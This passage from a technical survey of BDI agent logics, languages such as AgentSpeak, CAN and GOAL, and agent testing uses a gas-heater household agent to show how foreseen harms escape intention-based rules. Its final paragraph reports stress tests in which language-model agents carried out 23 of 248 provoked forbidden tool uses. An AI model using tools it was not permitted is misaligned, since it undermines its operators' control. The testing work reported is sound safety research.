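Rao and Georgeff's own solution depends on a condition that runs in only one direction. Every belief world must contain a goal world, and every goal world an intention world, but there may be additional goal and intention worlds that lie inside no belief world. The patient's attitudes might look like this:

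| World | Filling | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief world | on some paths | on every path with a filling |
| Intention world inside the belief world | yes | yes |
| Additional intention world | yes | no |

The patient has a filling in both intention worlds and therefore intends it. The pain occurs in only one of them, so the patient does not intend the pain, however firmly they believe that fillings hurt. The patient can still use this belief in planning, for example by taking along a strong painkiller.

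The additional world is odd, since the patient believes that a painless filling is impossible. The logic also permits this world without requiring it. This is partly a strength, because another patient might go to the dentist for the sake of the pain, and the logic has to allow for both. But it means that an agent's beliefs and main intention don't determine whether it intends a side effect, so whoever models the agent has to decide.

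The solution does not cover every kind of consequence either. A patient who intends the filling and also intends that any filling be painful still intends the pain. Agents also still intend the logical consequences of what they intend, so someone who intends a filling and a polish necessarily intends a filling. Meyer and colleagues describe another approach, by Su and colleagues, that abandons the usual way of defining preference by sets of worlds. It excludes side effects, but an agent that prefers "a filling and a polish" no longer automatically prefers each of them.

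### Foreseen harm

It is right not to count a foreseen side effect as something the patient must intend, but this means that a safety rule against intending a harm does not stop an agent from knowingly causing it as a side effect. Suppose the household agent that can close the window and light a gas heater has the clause predicting carbon monoxide when it does both. Its designer replaces the original prohibition with □¬I*gas*, which says that the agent never intends carbon monoxide to collect.

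An agent intends to warm a bedroom by closing the window and lighting the heater, and believes that carbon monoxide will inevitably collect. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, it need not intend the gas to collect, just as a dental patient who expects pain need not intend it. If the agent doesn't intend the harm, a model checker would correctly report that it satisfies a rule against intending to harm anyone, even though its plan would poison anyone sleeping in the room.

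The designer could write a rule about belief as well:

□¬(I*a* ∧ B(*a* → ◊*harm*))

This rule forbids the agent from intending any action *a* that it believes will lead to harm. Kowalski's prohibitions have a similar effect, because the agent tests them against every consequence it derives from a candidate action, whatever its reason for considering that action. The new rule would stop the household agent, but it would also stop the patient from going to the dentist if pain counts as harm. The designer must therefore specify which harms the rule covers, or how much benefit outweighs them.

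The new rule also shares a weakness of Kowalski's prohibitions. An agent without the clause about carbon monoxide would satisfy the rule and still carry out the same plan.

### When beliefs and desires conflict

The logics above describe attitudes that already fit together, but an agent often starts with attitudes that clash. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, developing work first published in 2000, represents both beliefs and desires as default rules, which the agent applies unless something contradicts them. One of his examples is a hiker with three rules:

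1. it will rain (belief);
2. if it rains, I will get wet (belief);
3. if it rains, I would like not to get wet (desire).

The first rule implies that it will rain. The second and third rules then both apply but contradict each other. If beliefs take priority, the hiker applies the second rule, concludes "I will get wet", and discards the third. The hiker can then plan for being wet. If desires take priority, the hiker applies the third rule first and concludes "I will not get wet", which blocks the second rule. This hiker expects to walk through the rain and stay dry, so sees no reason to pack spare clothes.

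Thomason gives beliefs priority over desires to prevent wishful thinking. Without this rule, someone whose umbrella is at home could plan to have it in an hour simply by waiting. The rule does not settle conflicts between desires. If a wet hiker wants dry clothes but also wants to avoid the two extra hours of walking needed to get them, the logic produces two acceptable outcomes, and the hiker has to choose between them.

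Giving beliefs priority over desires does not prevent all wishful thinking. Suppose someone would like decaf coffee and believes they can have it only if the café has some, but has no other belief about what the café stocks. From the desire they conclude "I will have decaf", and from the belief they then conclude "the café has decaf". The priority rule does not block this reasoning because no belief contradicts the desire. Thomason acknowledges the problem. An agent that reasoned this way about safety could conclude that a room had fresh air just because its plan required it.

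The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues introduced in 2001, adds obligations to beliefs, intentions and desires. The order in which an agent applies the four kinds of rules determines its character. A realistic agent puts beliefs first. Among realistic agents, a "social" one puts obligations before desires, and a "selfish" one puts desires before obligations. If the household agent has an obligation to keep the window open while the heater burns and a desire to shut out the cold, the social version leaves the window open and the selfish version closes it.

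An engineer can read such an ordering and check that the program follows it. But obligations often have conditions, which the agent tests against its beliefs. If the agent must keep the window open while the heater is on, but wrongly believes the heater is off, even the social version may close the window.

### From worlds to programs

Cohen and Levesque's theory influenced working systems. According to Creel (2005), in a thesis also titled *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, it contributed to Nick Jennings's work on industrial robotics and to STEAM, Milind Tambe's system for teams of agents. Creel adds that Cohen and Levesque meant the theory as a specification for designers, so agents do not have to reason with it themselves.

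A specification is only useful for verification if someone can tell whether a program meets it. A running agent contains a database and some plans, not a set of infinite trees, and the logics gave no general method for working out which trees a given database represents. An engineer could prove that every single-minded agent has some property without being able to establish that a particular program was single-minded. Rao and Georgeff (1995) complained that theories of such agents and their implementations had developed "with little or no connection between them". They also reported the criticism that the logics lacked complete sets of axioms and efficient methods of computation.

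Some later work narrowed the gap between the logics and agent programs. KARO, a logic that Meyer and colleagues describe, gives the agent an explicit agenda of actions, with operations for adding and removing them. The agent cannot remove an action it still intends, so the logic captures persistence without referring to an infinite future. Koen Hindriks and colleagues found an almost exact match between Cohen and Levesque's logic and an agent programming language called GOAL. The main exception was the persistence of intentions, which is central to Cohen and Levesque's definition but which GOAL could not express. Other researchers defined belief and intention directly from the program's data, so that B*full* is true when the agent's database contains *full*.

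## AgentSpeak and its successors: plans that do not state their consequences

Programmers write most BDI agents in a family of languages that goes back to the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which researchers at SRI International built in the 1980s. Agents in these languages look up ready-made plans, whereas Kowalski's agent derives its actions from clauses about their consequences. Looking up plans lets the agents react quickly, but their programs usually contain no statement that a plan achieves its goal.

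Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, tested PRS on a robot called Flakey, which played an astronaut's assistant on a space station. When an astronaut asks for a wrench, the robot works out where it should be, plans a route and sets off. If, on the way, the robot notices a warning light for one of the station's jets, it deals with the fault and then goes back to fetching the wrench. Most planning programs of the time were badly suited to this, because they worked out a whole course of action before moving, and the search could take exponentially long. Such a planner also lacks information that becomes available only after it starts acting, such as which lane to take on a drive to the airport. PRS therefore had a library of procedures made up largely of subgoals, and it worked out the details of each subgoal only when the robot reached it. Georgeff and Ingrand,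 in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, list two other uses of PRS: handling malfunctions on the space shuttle and assessing threats.

In 1996 Anand Rao defined AgentSpeak(L), a small formal language that works on the same principles. *Integrating Action Calculi and AgentSpeak* (Thielscher, 2010) describes it as arguably the most influential language of its kind. Rafael Bordini, Jomi Hübner and colleagues developed Jason, an extended version of AgentSpeak that runs on Java.

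### How the interpreter picks a plan

An AgentSpeak plan has three parts. The trigger is an event, usually the arrival of a new goal or belief. The context condition is what the agent must believe for the plan to be usable. The body is a sequence of steps, which can be actions, subgoals, tests or changes to the agent's beliefs. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, give a plan for eating, which looks like this in Jason's notation:

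```
+!eat : has_money & not has_food
   <- !go_to_shop; buy_food; !go_home; eat; +eaten.
```

The trigger, `+!eat`, occurs when the agent adopts the goal to eat. The context condition, `not has_food`, follows the colon and holds when the agent has no belief that it has food. In the body, an exclamation mark introduces a subgoal and a plus sign adds a belief.

In each cycle, the interpreter updates the agent's beliefs from its sensors and selects one waiting event. It collects the relevant plans, whose triggers match the event, and keeps the applicable ones, whose context conditions hold according to the agent's beliefs. If several remain, it normally takes the first one in the program file. The chosen plan's body becomes a new intention, or goes on top of an existing intention if the event was a subgoal of that intention. The interpreter then selects an intention and executes one step of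 it.

Suppose the agent has money and no food, and has one-step plans for walking to the shop and walking home. With no other events to deal with, it takes seven cycles to eat.

| Cycle | New event | Step executed | Steps of the "eat" plan still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goal `eat` | set the subgoal `go_to_shop` | buy food, go home, eat, record "eaten" |
| 2 | goal `go_to_shop` | walk to the shop | buy food, go home, eat, record "eaten" |
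| 3 | none | buy food | go home, eat, record "eaten" |
| 4 | none | set the subgoal `go_home` | eat, record "eaten" |
| 5 | goal `go_home` | walk home | eat, record "eaten" |
| 6 | none | eat | record "eaten" |
| 7 | none | add the belief `eaten` | none |

The interpreter tests the context condition only in cycle 1. If the agent loses its money on the way to the shop, it keeps walking and discovers the problem only when it tries to pay. Barkan and Kaminka, in *Robots Predictive Execution Monitoring in BDI Recipes*, describe a more serious case, in which a Mars rover sets out to visit three sites and needs its drill only at the last one. If the drill broke on the way to the first site, most if not all existing BDI systems would not notice the problem until the rover reached the third.

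The agent's beliefs can also lag behind its actions. No step in the plan records that the agent has food after cycle 3, so unless a sensor reports the food, the agent carries it home while still believing it has none. In cycle 7, the agent can instead believe it has eaten when it has not. It adds that belief because it has reached the end of the plan, and nothing checks whether it ate, so the belief will be false if the eating subsystem wrongly reports success.

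### What the plan leaves out

A consequence clause for the same task might be "the agent is fed if it eats while it has food". This statement can be true or false, so an engineer can test it. The AgentSpeak plan is an instruction for what to do when the goal `eat` arrives, and it does not state that following it will leave the agent fed.

This is easy to miss because the names are English words. The program contains a goal called `eat`, an action called `eat` and a belief called `eaten`. A reader naturally connects them, but the interpreter only matches the goal's name with the plan's trigger. If a programmer changed the goal's name to `polish_shoes` in both places, an agent given that goal would go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat it and finish without reporting an error.

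Georgeff and Lansky, who invented PRS, had a richer idea of what a plan means. They thought that a procedure's body and its invocation condition together express "a declarative fact about the effects" of actions under certain conditions. In *Procedural Knowledge*, Georgeff and Lansky (1986) had already given procedures two formal meanings, one as statements about effects and one as instructions for achieving goals. Read as a statement about effects, the "eat" plan means that an agent with money and no food will have eaten if it completes these steps. But an interpreter can execute the plan without anyone having checked that this is true.

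One of Thielscher's examples shows how much the two meanings can differ. An agent has to find some gold and take it to its home square. Its plan for the goal "have the gold" is to grab the gold, return home and drop it. The plan works as an instruction, because the gold ends up where the designer wants it, but it is false as a statement about effects, because the agent no longer has the gold when the plan ends. AgentSpeak accepts the plan anyway, because languages of this kind have what de Silva and colleagues call procedural goals, or "goals to do", which count as achieved when the plan finishes.

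The program alone therefore cannot show that a plan works. To prove that the "eat" plan feeds the agent, an engineer has to add facts about shops, food and eating that the programmer knew but did not write down.

The household agent with a window and a gas heater loses even more when a programmer rewrites it in this style:

```
+!warm_bedroom : window_open & sun_shining
   <- close_window.
+!warm_bedroom : heater_in_bedroom & heater_has_gas
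   <- light_heater.
```

Neither rule now states the conclusion "the bedroom becomes warm", which remains only in the goal's name. The heater plan's context condition now combines the precondition for lighting the heater with the condition under which the heater warms the bedroom. The prohibition on carbon monoxide is also gone, because the interpreter never predicts an action's effects before performing it.

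On a sunny afternoon, this agent closes the window and stops, because it follows only one plan for each goal. In the evening the room is cold again and the goal returns. The window is now shut, so only the heater plan is applicable, and the agent lights a gas heater in a closed room.

A programmer who foresees the danger can add `window_open` to the heater plan's context condition and `not heater_burning` to the window plan's. This would prevent the accident if the agent's beliefs are accurate. But the program would not record why the conditions are there, and a later programmer might remove them to make the agent better at heating the room.

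### Goals that can fail: CAN

One way to restore part of the missing connection is to write down how the agent can tell that it has succeeded. CAN, a language that Michael Winikoff and colleagues introduced in 2002, does this with declarative goals, which name a condition to make true. They take the form:

Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*)

Here *s* is the success condition, *P* is the program for achieving it and *f* is a failure condition. For example, an agent might pursue the goal of not being hungry with the "eat" plan, and give up if it believes that every shop is closed. If a friend brings dinner while the agent is on its way to the shop, the agent believes it is no longer hungry and drops the rest of the plan. If it finishes the plan and still believes it is hungry, it starts again.

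CAN also specifies what happens when a plan gets stuck. The agent keeps a record of the other relevant plans and tries one that its current beliefs allow. Practical BDI systems already had such failure handling, but AgentSpeak's formal definition left it out.

*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) shows that agents written in AgentSpeak or CAN can still commit to goals in the wrong way. Suppose a thirsty agent goes to a shop for soda and finds that it has sold out, though there is plenty of bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may abandon the whole goal of quenching its thirst because it cannot take the next step of its plan. A CAN agent may wait in the shop indefinitely for a soda delivery because it has a declarative goal of having soda and doesn't believe that goal is impossible.

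Sardina and Padgham's extension, CANPLAN2, lets the agent give up on the soda if it can act now on another plan for quenching its thirst, so it buys the water. If it has no usable alternative, it keeps its current plan and waits, since dropping the plan would gain nothing. CANPLAN2 also prevents an agent from adopting a declarative goal if its library has no relevant plan for it.

This requires the programmer to write success and failure conditions that the agent can recognise. If the household agent's heater works but someone has left the bedroom door open, the agent may keep retrying its heating plan until a failure condition stops it. Retrying also greatly increases the number of paths that a tester has to consider.

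The success test also has a weakness, because it depends on the agent's beliefs. In Sardina and Padgham's language, each action lists the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, and the agent updates its beliefs from those lists immediately after performing the action. If lighting the heater is listed as making "the bedroom is warm" true, the agent will believe this as soon as it lights the heater and will drop the goal, even if the room is still freezing. The test is independent of the plan only if the agent gets this belief from a thermometer.

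Even with a thermometer, the success condition covers only what the designer wants. A warm bedroom full of carbon monoxide satisfies it.

### Looking ahead

Sardina and Padgham point out that BDI systems rely on the assumption that an agent should eventually succeed, provided success is possible, if it leaves its choices as late as possible and tries another plan whenever one fails. This often holds, but not when a poor choice uses up something the agent needs later. Suppose the hungry agent can walk to the shop or take the bus, and has enough money for the bus fare or the food but not both. If the bus plan comes first in the file, the agent will arrive unable to buy anything, and switching to the walking plan won't help because the money is already spent.

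CANPLAN, the predecessor of CANPLAN2, lets a programmer make the agent look ahead. Before the agent acts, a planner uses the lists of what each action changes to search the agent's library for a complete combination of plans that should achieve the goal. The planner would find that taking the bus leaves no money for food, so the agent would walk. Other systems use planners more sparingly. Barkan and Kaminka describe one by Walczak and colleagues that calls a planner only when the existing plans cannot achieve the goal.

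Lookahead takes time, and its predictions depend on the lists being right. It also does not help the agent notice later changes. According to Barkan and Kaminka, a BDI agent that has found a plan this way still follows it until it reaches a step it can't perform.

Barkan and Kaminka's own method checks the remaining steps while the robot is running, without requiring a full description of what each step does. Each step comes with a list of the beliefs it might change, but not the values they might take. When the program simulates a step, it marks those beliefs as "unknown" and follows every path that could still be open. Without stated effects, even checking whether a plan might still work takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible futures grows faster than exponentially in the general case. Barkan and Kaminka found ways to discard many of these futures without missing a predictable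 failure, but evaluating the methods took about 4,000 hours of computer time.

### Actions with stated effects: GOAL

In GOAL, the language that Koen Hindriks and colleagues compared with Cohen and Levesque's logic, each action has a precondition and a postcondition. The postcondition supplies the missing information by listing what should be true after the action. For example, lighting the heater might have "the heater has gas" as its precondition and "the heater is burning" and "the bedroom is warm" as its postcondition. Separate rules determine which actions the agent may choose, given its goals and beliefs. One rule might allow the agent to light the heater if it has the goal of a warm bedroom and believes the heater is in the bedroom.

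An engineer can now check that the rule picks an action whose stated effects include the goal. The AgentSpeak plans for the heater and the window did not allow this check. GOAL's goals are also declarative, so the agent drops a goal because it believes the goal has come true, not because it has finished a plan.

In its basic form, though, GOAL uses postconditions to update the agent's beliefs after an action, not to choose the action. A programmer could write a rule to draw a bath when the bedroom is cold, and the interpreter would follow it even though no postcondition connects baths with warm bedrooms. An engineer can find this error by reading the program or running a separate analysis, but the language does not rule it out.

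The programmer has to describe every action's effects and keep the descriptions accurate. As in CANPLAN2, a false postcondition makes the agent believe it has succeeded and drop the goal. For actions that take time or often fail, the programmer can leave the postcondition empty and rely on sensors to detect the result. This avoids false beliefs, but the action's purpose is then missing from the program.

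Thielscher proposes leaving AgentSpeak's plans as they are and adding a separate theory of actions, written in one of the richer logics for reasoning about change. The plans still determine what the agent does, while the theory determines what it believes after each action. He proves that his translation of AgentSpeak into logic matches the standard way of executing plans, so programmers can keep the language they know. In the gold example, the theory could imply that the agent no longer has the gold after dropping it. An engineer could then show that the plan for having the gold leaves the agent without it. Someone still has to write the theory, and it faces the same problems of exceptions and indirect effects as Kowalski's clauses.

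### Working out the outcomes in advance

*Declarative Preferences in Reactive BDI Agents* (Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2020) addresses a related problem. AgentSpeak programmers rank plans by their order in the file, which doesn't show why they prefer one plan to another. The paper's method works out each plan's possible outcomes before the agent runs, then orders the plans by preference.

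The programmer annotates an ordinary agent program with the expected effects of each basic action and the agent's preferences between states of the world. A translator then turns the program into an answer set program, a kind of logic program for which a solver finds every set of conclusions that satisfies all the rules. Each set, called an answer set, describes one possible run of the agent from one starting situation. The method compares the final states of the runs, ranks the plans separately for each situation, and writes a new agent program with the plans in ranked order. The new program leaves out the effects and preferences, so it runs at full speed on an ordinary interpreter such as Jason.

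In their example, a player can approach a match in three ways: play for fun, do whatever it takes to win, or play safe to avoid losing. The player likes having the spectators' support unless it is last in the rankings, in which case it prefers to win. If it is first, it prefers to enjoy itself. The solver finds 192 answer sets, 36 of which begin with the goal of playing a match. For a first-ranked player, the method puts playing for fun ahead of playing to win.

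This is clearer, because anyone can now read why the agent prefers one plan to another. But the method does not test whether a plan achieves its goal. One of its axioms states that whenever the agent completes a goal, the goal is true. In the match example, the listed effects of opportunistic play are that the player loses the spectators' support and does not lose the match, but winning is not listed. The method predicts a win only because opportunistic play is the plan for the goal `win`, and the axiom makes that goal true once the plan has finished.

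If the household agent were analyzed this way, a programmer could delete every listed effect of lighting the heater, and the analysis would still predict a warm bedroom. Without the axiom, the same translation could check whether the effects of a plan's actions achieve its goal, but the programmer would have to list those effects much more completely.

Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues also judge each plan by its best possible outcome, reasoning that the agent itself, and not an adversary, will make the later choices. This is sensible for choosing between ways to play a match, but less so when what happens later depends on a leaking heater rather than on the agent. A safety engineer would also want to see the worst outcome.

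The main drawback is that exploring every situation and outcome is computationally intractable in general, and Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues present their program only as a proof of concept. The program also works only with simple true-or-false facts, so a programmer who wanted one rule for any heater in any room would have to write a separate version for each combination of heater and room.

### How much people use these languages

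The surveys that Logan brings together in *An Agent Programming Manifesto* (2016) found little use of BDI languages in industry. They make it hard to believe Fisher, Dennis and Webster's 2013 statement that industry was making more and more use of agent programming languages, given the large number of platforms available. In 2008, Dignum and Dignum asked developers of industrial agent systems what tools they had used. They received only 25 replies. At most six of the projects had used a BDI language, and none had used Jason. In 2014, Müller and Fischer examined 152 applications of agent technology and classed 46 as mature. Only about 10% of the mature applications clearly used a BDI platform, always the commercial platform JACK.

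These surveys have limits. Müller and Fischer's call for participation emphasised systems of many agents, which probably discouraged people who had built a single sophisticated agent from responding. Müller and Fischer also could not always find out which platform an application used. Still, all the surveys support the same conclusion.

Supporters of the languages disagree about the remedy. Winikoff recommends that researchers stop designing new agent languages and work on how agents interact, which is what most applications are about. He also thinks the lack of ways to assure the behaviour of such systems discourages people from adopting them. Hindriks wants better tools, easier programming, more attention to testing and performance, and closer integration with other AI techniques.

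Logan thinks Winikoff and Hindriks have both misdiagnosed the problem. Developers may be concentrating on interaction because current languages give them too little help in building an intelligent individual agent. If so, Winikoff's advice could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Hindriks's improvements would be welcome, but Logan does not think their absence explains why so few people use the languages now. In his view, an intelligent agent has to weigh its possible goals against the time, cost and resources that each plan would need, and the languages must do more of this work for the programmer.

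Logan also doubts that agent languages have yet to catch on only because new styles of programming always take time to spread. Object-oriented programming, which organises software around self-contained units of data and code, took almost twenty years to become mainstream, but it spread because developers wanted to build programs with windows and menus, which were difficult to write in older languages. The equivalent applications for agent languages would be simple autonomous vehicles and robots that reason about their tasks, and developers were already building those in other languages.

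## Testing: counting the paths through an agent's plans

Most developers check a program by running it on a set of examples and looking for mistakes. Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, calculated how many examples a BDI agent would need. A whole agent of even modest size would need far too many to run, mainly because the agent tries another plan when one fails.

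The calculation uses a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into alternative plans and each plan into its subgoals and actions. The agent achieves a goal by completing every step of any one of that goal's plans. A path is one complete run through the tree, defined by which actions the agent tried, in what order, and whether each one succeeded.

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is large enough. Winikoff and Cranefield use "all paths", which requires at least one test for every path. They chose this strict criterion because an agent's earlier actions change its surroundings, so a plan that works well at the start of a run may work badly after another plan has failed halfway through.

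### A tree small enough to count by hand

Suppose a top goal has two plans. Each plan has two subgoals, which the agent pursues in order, and each subgoal has two plans of one action each. Any action can succeed or fail.

Suppose first that the agent never retries. A one-action plan has one successful path and one failed path. A subgoal has two such plans, so it has two successful paths and two failed ones. A top-level plan succeeds if both its subgoals do, which can happen in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. It can fail in 6 ways, because either the first subgoal fails (2 ways) or the first succeeds and the second fails (2 × 2 = 4 ways). The top goal can use either of two such plans, so it has 8 successful paths and 12 failed ones, or 20 in all.

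Now suppose that the agent tries the other plan when one fails, as many BDI platforms do. A subgoal can still succeed at the first attempt in 2 ways, but it can also succeed at the second attempt in 2 ways, which makes 4. It fails only if both plans fail, and this can happen in 2 orders. The new numbers then carry upwards:

| | Successful, no retrying | Failed, no retrying | Successful, retrying | Failed, retrying |
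|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-action plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subgoal | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 |
| Top-level plan | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 |
| Top goal | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 2 × 16 + 2 × 10 × 16 = 352 | 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 |

The total is now 552. Of the 352 successful paths, 320 are runs in which the first top-level plan failed and the second one worked.

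The general formulas give the same result. If a goal has *j* plans, each with *s* successful and *f* failed paths, then with retrying it has

- *j*! × *f*<sup>*j*</sup> failed paths;
- *s* × (*j* + *j*(*j* − 1)*f* + … + *j*! × *f*<sup>*j*−1</sup>) successful paths.

The factorial *j*! counts the orders in which the agent can try the plans. If a plan has *k* subgoals in sequence, each with *S* successful and *F* failed paths, it has

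- *S*<sup>*k*</sup> successful paths;
- *F* × (1 + *S* + … + *S*<sup>*k*−1</sup>) failed paths.

With retrying, a top-level plan has *S* = 4, *F* = 2 and *k* = 2, which gives 16 successful paths and 2 × (1 + 4) = 10 failed ones. The top goal has *s* = 16, *f* = 10 and *j* = 2, which gives 16 × (2 + 2 × 10) = 352 successful paths and 2 × 10² = 200 failed ones.

Winikoff and Cranefield's version of this tree also has an action before, between and after the subgoals, which raises the total to 2,946. To check that their model matched a real platform, they programmed two smaller trees in the BDI platform JACK and had it run every possible execution. JACK produced 6 and 162 paths, as they had predicted.

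### Larger trees

The numbers grow very quickly. Winikoff and Cranefield give these figures for four larger trees, all with the extra actions:

| Plans per goal | Subgoals per plan | Levels of goals | Actions in the tree | Successful / failed, no retrying | Successful / failed, retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 128 / 614 | 6.33 × 10¹² / 1.82 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 1,594,323 / 6,337,425 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ / 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
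| 2 | 3 | 4 | 776 | 1.10 × 10¹² / 6.52 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ / 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ / 4.18 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ / 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

A team could run all 742 tests for the first tree if the agent never retried. With retrying, the tree has more than 24 trillion paths, and testing them all at a million per second would take most of a year.

Retrying has this effect because a failure no longer ends the run. Each way one plan can fail starts many longer runs, one for each way the next plan can turn out. This happens at every level of the tree, so the number of possible runs multiplies.

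The same mechanism makes the agent robust. If each action has a 5% chance of failing, the top goal of a tree with three plans per goal, three subgoals per plan and three levels fails 72% of the time without retrying, because a single failed action anywhere in the run makes it fail. With retrying, it fails 0.81% of the time. A fourth level raises these figures to 98% and 0.86%.

The low failure rate also makes testing harder. If each action fails 1% of the time, the top goal fails in only 0.006% of runs, or about one in 17,000. But the tree has more failed paths than successful ones, so a tester who ran the agent repeatedly under normal conditions would rarely see most of the behaviour that needed testing.

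### Conventional programs and a real agent

Few developers test every path of any program, so a large number of paths does not by itself show that agents are unusually hard to test. Winikoff and Cranefield therefore compared their trees with conventional programs made up of statements, sequences and if-then choices, without loops. When *m* is a multiple of three, a program with *m* statements has at most 3<sup>*m*/3</sup> paths, which it reaches by making one three-way choice after another. A program with 62 statements has at most about 7 billion paths, compared with 24 trillion for the agent with 62 actions. With 776 statements, the maximum is 2.5 × 10¹²³, compared with 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ for the agent with 776 actions.

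Typical programs have far fewer paths than the maximum. Of the 366,080 possible programs with nine statements, only 16 have the maximum of 27 paths, and the average is about 6. The comparison therefore overstates how hard conventional programs are to test, and agents are still much harder. But running 7 billion tests is also impossible in practice, and people do rely on conventional programs of that size, so failing the all-paths criterion can't by itself make a program unfit for use.

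Real agents are also less regular than these trees. Winikoff and Cranefield analysed a prototype at Daimler that used BDI agents to run business processes. Its tree has 57 goals, with alternative plans only at the bottom. If each plan has one action, the tree has about 1.1 million paths without retrying and 1.6 trillion with it. If each plan has four actions, it has about 1.3 × 10²¹ paths with retrying. The prototype's developers defined ten test scenarios and reported that finding context conditions that worked in all ten was a big challenge.

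### Taking every branch once

A weaker criterion, "all edges", requires the tests to take every branch in the program at least once, but not every combination of branches. In *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016), this criterion needs far fewer tests. By Winikoff's equations, the small tree with 552 paths needs only 24. For each choice of first plan, 4 tests cover the ways it can succeed, and 8 more cover its failures together with the whole of the second plan.

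*BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) gives higher figures, which also allow for goals that fail because none of their plans is usable. The last column shows the most tests that a conventional program of the same size could need if 1% of its statements were exception handlers. Exception handlers deal with errors somewhat as an agent's alternative plans do.

| Actions or statements | Agent, plans always usable | Agent, plans sometimes unusable | Conventional program |
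|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 78 | 141 | 122 |
| 363 | 2,961 | 6,391 | 1,801 |
| 776 | 808 | 1,585 | 6,940 |
| 627 | 4,767 | 10,777 | 4,362 |

A team could run any of these test sets. By this criterion, agents are still harder to test than conventional programs in three of the four cases, but the gap is much smaller. Turning off retrying barely changes the number of tests, although it enormously changes the number of paths.

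All edges is a low standard. Winikoff quotes a textbook that calls it "the generally accepted minimum" for ordinary software, and he argues that the history of an agent's actions may matter more than it does in other programs. A version of the household agent shows what such tests can miss. To warm the bedroom, it first tries to close the window and open the curtains to let in the sun. If either action fails, it lights the gas heater. Three tests take every branch:

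1. The window closes and the curtains open, so the agent never tries the heater.
2. The window sticks open, and the heater lights.
3. The window closes, the curtains jam, and the heater fails to light.

None of these runs endangers anyone. The dangerous run is the one where the window closes, the curtains jam and the heater lights, because the failed plan has left the room sealed. This program has only five paths, so testing them all would include the dangerous one. In a larger tree, a path like this could be one of trillions.

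Even then, somebody would have to recognise that the run was dangerous. Winikoff and Cranefield distinguish a successful run, in which the agent completes its goal, from a correct one, in which it behaves as its specification requires. The path counts don't capture this difference. For example, a traffic controller that turns every light at a junction green may have achieved its goal, but its behaviour is wrong. A controller that cannot route cars over a blocked bridge is right to fail.

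### Relaxing the assumptions

The all-paths figures depend on several assumptions, and relaxing them moves the numbers in both directions.

The calculation counts every order in which the agent could try a goal's plans. Winikoff and Cranefield justify this by pointing out that different plans may be usable at different times. But many interpreters take the first usable plan in the file. If every plan were always usable, such an interpreter would try them in the same order each time, and the small tree would have 25 paths instead of 552. The 62-action tree would still have about 55 million, so counting different orders accounts for much of the growth but not all.

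A plan is usable only when its context condition holds, which can add or remove paths. If a goal can also fail because no remaining plan suits the situation, the small tree has 2,133 paths. The total falls back to 20 if the conditions of a goal's two plans never hold in the same run, because the agent then has nothing to retry.

Unusable plans also make the agent less robust. Suppose that in the three-level tree, where each action has a 5% chance of failing, there is also a 5% chance that the agent finds no usable plan each time it looks for one. The top goal's failure rate with retrying then rises from 0.81% to 12.8%. The calculation also assumes that actions fail independently, but a power cut could stop all of a goal's plans at once, and then retrying would not help.

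The assumption that subgoals are independent is more problematic. The formulas multiply because they combine every outcome of one subgoal with every outcome of the next, though some combinations may be impossible in practice. If the subgoals had no influence on one another, testers could check each one separately, with six short tests per subgoal in the small tree. The all-paths criterion is worth the extra tests only when earlier outcomes affect later ones. Winikoff and Cranefield think that this is often the case and that testers can rarely reproduce every situation in which an agent might pursue a subgoal.

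Even if few actions fail, there can be too many paths to test them all. In the tree with 363 actions, about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths remain when at most a tenth of the actions in a run fail. Allowing an agent to pursue subgoals in parallel adds more paths, since two runs of five actions each can interleave in 252 ways.

### Testing in practice

In *Seamless Integration and Testing for MAS Engineering*, Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers consider even the all-edges numbers too high, but they still recommend testing. They needed to develop agents alongside colleagues who were writing ordinary software, so they translated agent programs into code that standard testing tools could handle. Such tests can find mistakes without covering everything. In *Testing Requirements via User and System Stories in Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and colleagues (2022) found requirements that an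 agent application did not meet.

Developers often want to use simulation to test agents that act in the physical world. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* that BDI developers still lack a practical, general way to do this with the same code they will deploy. Some maintain a separate version for the simulator, which can stop matching the deployed one. Baiardi and colleagues built a prototype that runs the same program in simulation and in deployment, and tried it on a simulated group of drones. They warn that the results can mislead if the simulator divides time too coarsely. For instance, if it treats a whole reasoning cycle as one event, nothing can change between the agent's observation and its action. The simulator's rules about the effects of actions can also be incomplete, just as an agent's consequence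 clauses can.

Tests for newer agents, which rely on language models, often fall short of even the all-edges minimum. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured the tests that came with ten widely used agents. On average, the tests covered 36.84% of the branches in an agent's ordinary program code, with a range of 3.61% to 61.26% across the ten agents. They then generated more tests and found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown.

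In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) apply a similar idea to the connections between several language-model agents and their tools. Their tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted uses of tools and 36 of 48 routes for handing work from one agent to another. They also tried to provoke 248 forbidden uses of tools, and 23 of them occurred. They note that exercising every connection would not by itself show that the agents were correct or safe.

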